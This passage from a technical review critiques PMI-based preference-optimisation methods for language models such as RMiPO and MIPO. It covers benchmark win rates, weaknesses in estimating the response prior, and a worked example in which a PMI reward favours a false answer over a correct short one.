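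The estimate of p(y) is another weak point. Liao and colleagues calculate it with the model being trained by scoring the complete response without its prompt, as Li and colleagues did in 2015. Without a prompt, a language model predicts how a document begins rather than how an assistant replies. An opening such as "That's a great question" might therefore look rarer than it is in conversation, which would give it a misleadingly high PMI. The estimate also changes as training updates the model.

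These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. SimPER is a recent reference-free loss that uses neither a margin nor PMI.

| Method | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

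RMiPO did clearly better than DPO and SimPO, used less memory than DPO, and needed tuning only for the learning rate. But it scored about the same as SimPER, so PMI is not necessary for results this good. Even when Liao and colleagues let the margin vary only between 1.0 and 1.2, so that PMI could hardly affect the loss, the two instruct models scored 36.9 and 47.5 and kept most of their advantage over SimPO.

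PMI may also have distinguished poorly between chosen and rejected responses. After training, the margins for the Llama instruct model clustered near 1.4. The formula gives that value when the chosen response's PMI is less than 0.2 nats higher than the rejected response's.

The experiments cover instruction following, reasoning, safety and training cost, but none measures genericness, diversity or the response prior. The only direct illustration is one prompt about including varied cultures and political views, which RMiPO answers more concretely than SimPO or SimPER. A single example can't show that answers became less generic across prompts.

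(The similarly named InfoPO, which Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, proposed, concerns mutual information between responses and preference labels for a given prompt, so it doesn't subtract the response prior.)

### Relevance without quality

PMI measures how well a response identifies its prompt. If there are N equally likely prompts, p(y) is at least p(y|x)/N, so PMI can't exceed log N. Any response that only one prompt could have produced reaches this limit, whether it is right, wrong or badly written. Nam and colleagues trained some of their models on 5,000 grade-school problems, for which the limit is 8.5 nats. A correct solution and a faulty one to the same problem would normally both reach it.

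It is therefore surprising that MIPO also improved accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy on four tests rose by 7.5 percentage points for Llama 1B and by 0.5 to 2.6 points for the other models. Sharpening may explain part of this. When the answer is one of four letters, each letter has a similar prior, so PMI ranks the letters by likelihood, and training makes the most likely letter even more probable. The trained models did become more confident in their correct answers.

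Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, give the clearest evidence that matching responses to prompts is not the same as judging their quality. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, using real image captions as the chosen responses. When the rejected captions came from other images, the counterpart of MIPO's random prompts, the scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of human preferences because it had learned to rely on length and style. In theory, the scorer learns from such pairs the PMI between image and caption, which can be equal for an accurate and an inaccurate caption on the same topic.

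Pairs that differed in one fact, such as the same caption with the red fence changed to blue, worked much better. Similarly, MIPO's best rejected responses answered the same question and lacked only the personalisation. In both studies, an easy contrast taught the model less about what makes an answer good. But MIPO's random prompts did bring some improvement on mathematics, and Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scorer rather than a chatbot, so their failure doesn't directly apply to MIPO.

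An explicit PMI reward also depends heavily on the estimate of p(y). *PromptNCE* (2026) treats estimating PMI with language models as an open challenge and provides a benchmark for it. Optimisation magnifies errors in the estimate. At β = 0.1, underestimating log p(y) by one nat multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 in the ideal policy. Responses gain most when the estimate puts their prior too low, and these can include odd or garbled text, as with the ungrammatical replies of MMI-antiLM. The reference model's probability still counts against such text, but a large enough error outweighs it.

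Even exact PMI can be harmful when the best answer is short and common. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. The probabilities here are invented, and the last two columns show shares among these three replies, with β = 1:

| Reply | Probability after the question | Response prior | PMI (nats) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 74% | 3% |
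| "No, 91 is 7 × 13." | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 6.9 | 25% | 92% |
| "Yes, 91 is prime." | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 6.9 | 1% | 5% |

The user gets an explanation more often, which is an improvement. But the false reply also becomes more common than the plain "No", because it names the number in the question. "No" has a high response prior because it is the answer to many questions, so subtracting the prior penalises "No" even where it is correct.

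A separate signal for quality could prevent this. When Nam and colleagues added a PMI reward to a judge's score, the average win rate rose for four of the five models compared with the judge alone, and fell by four points for the fifth, Llama 3B. The combination gave the best result for the 7B model. The judge was scoring personalisation, so no one has yet shown that the combination makes ordinary answers both more specific and more accurate.
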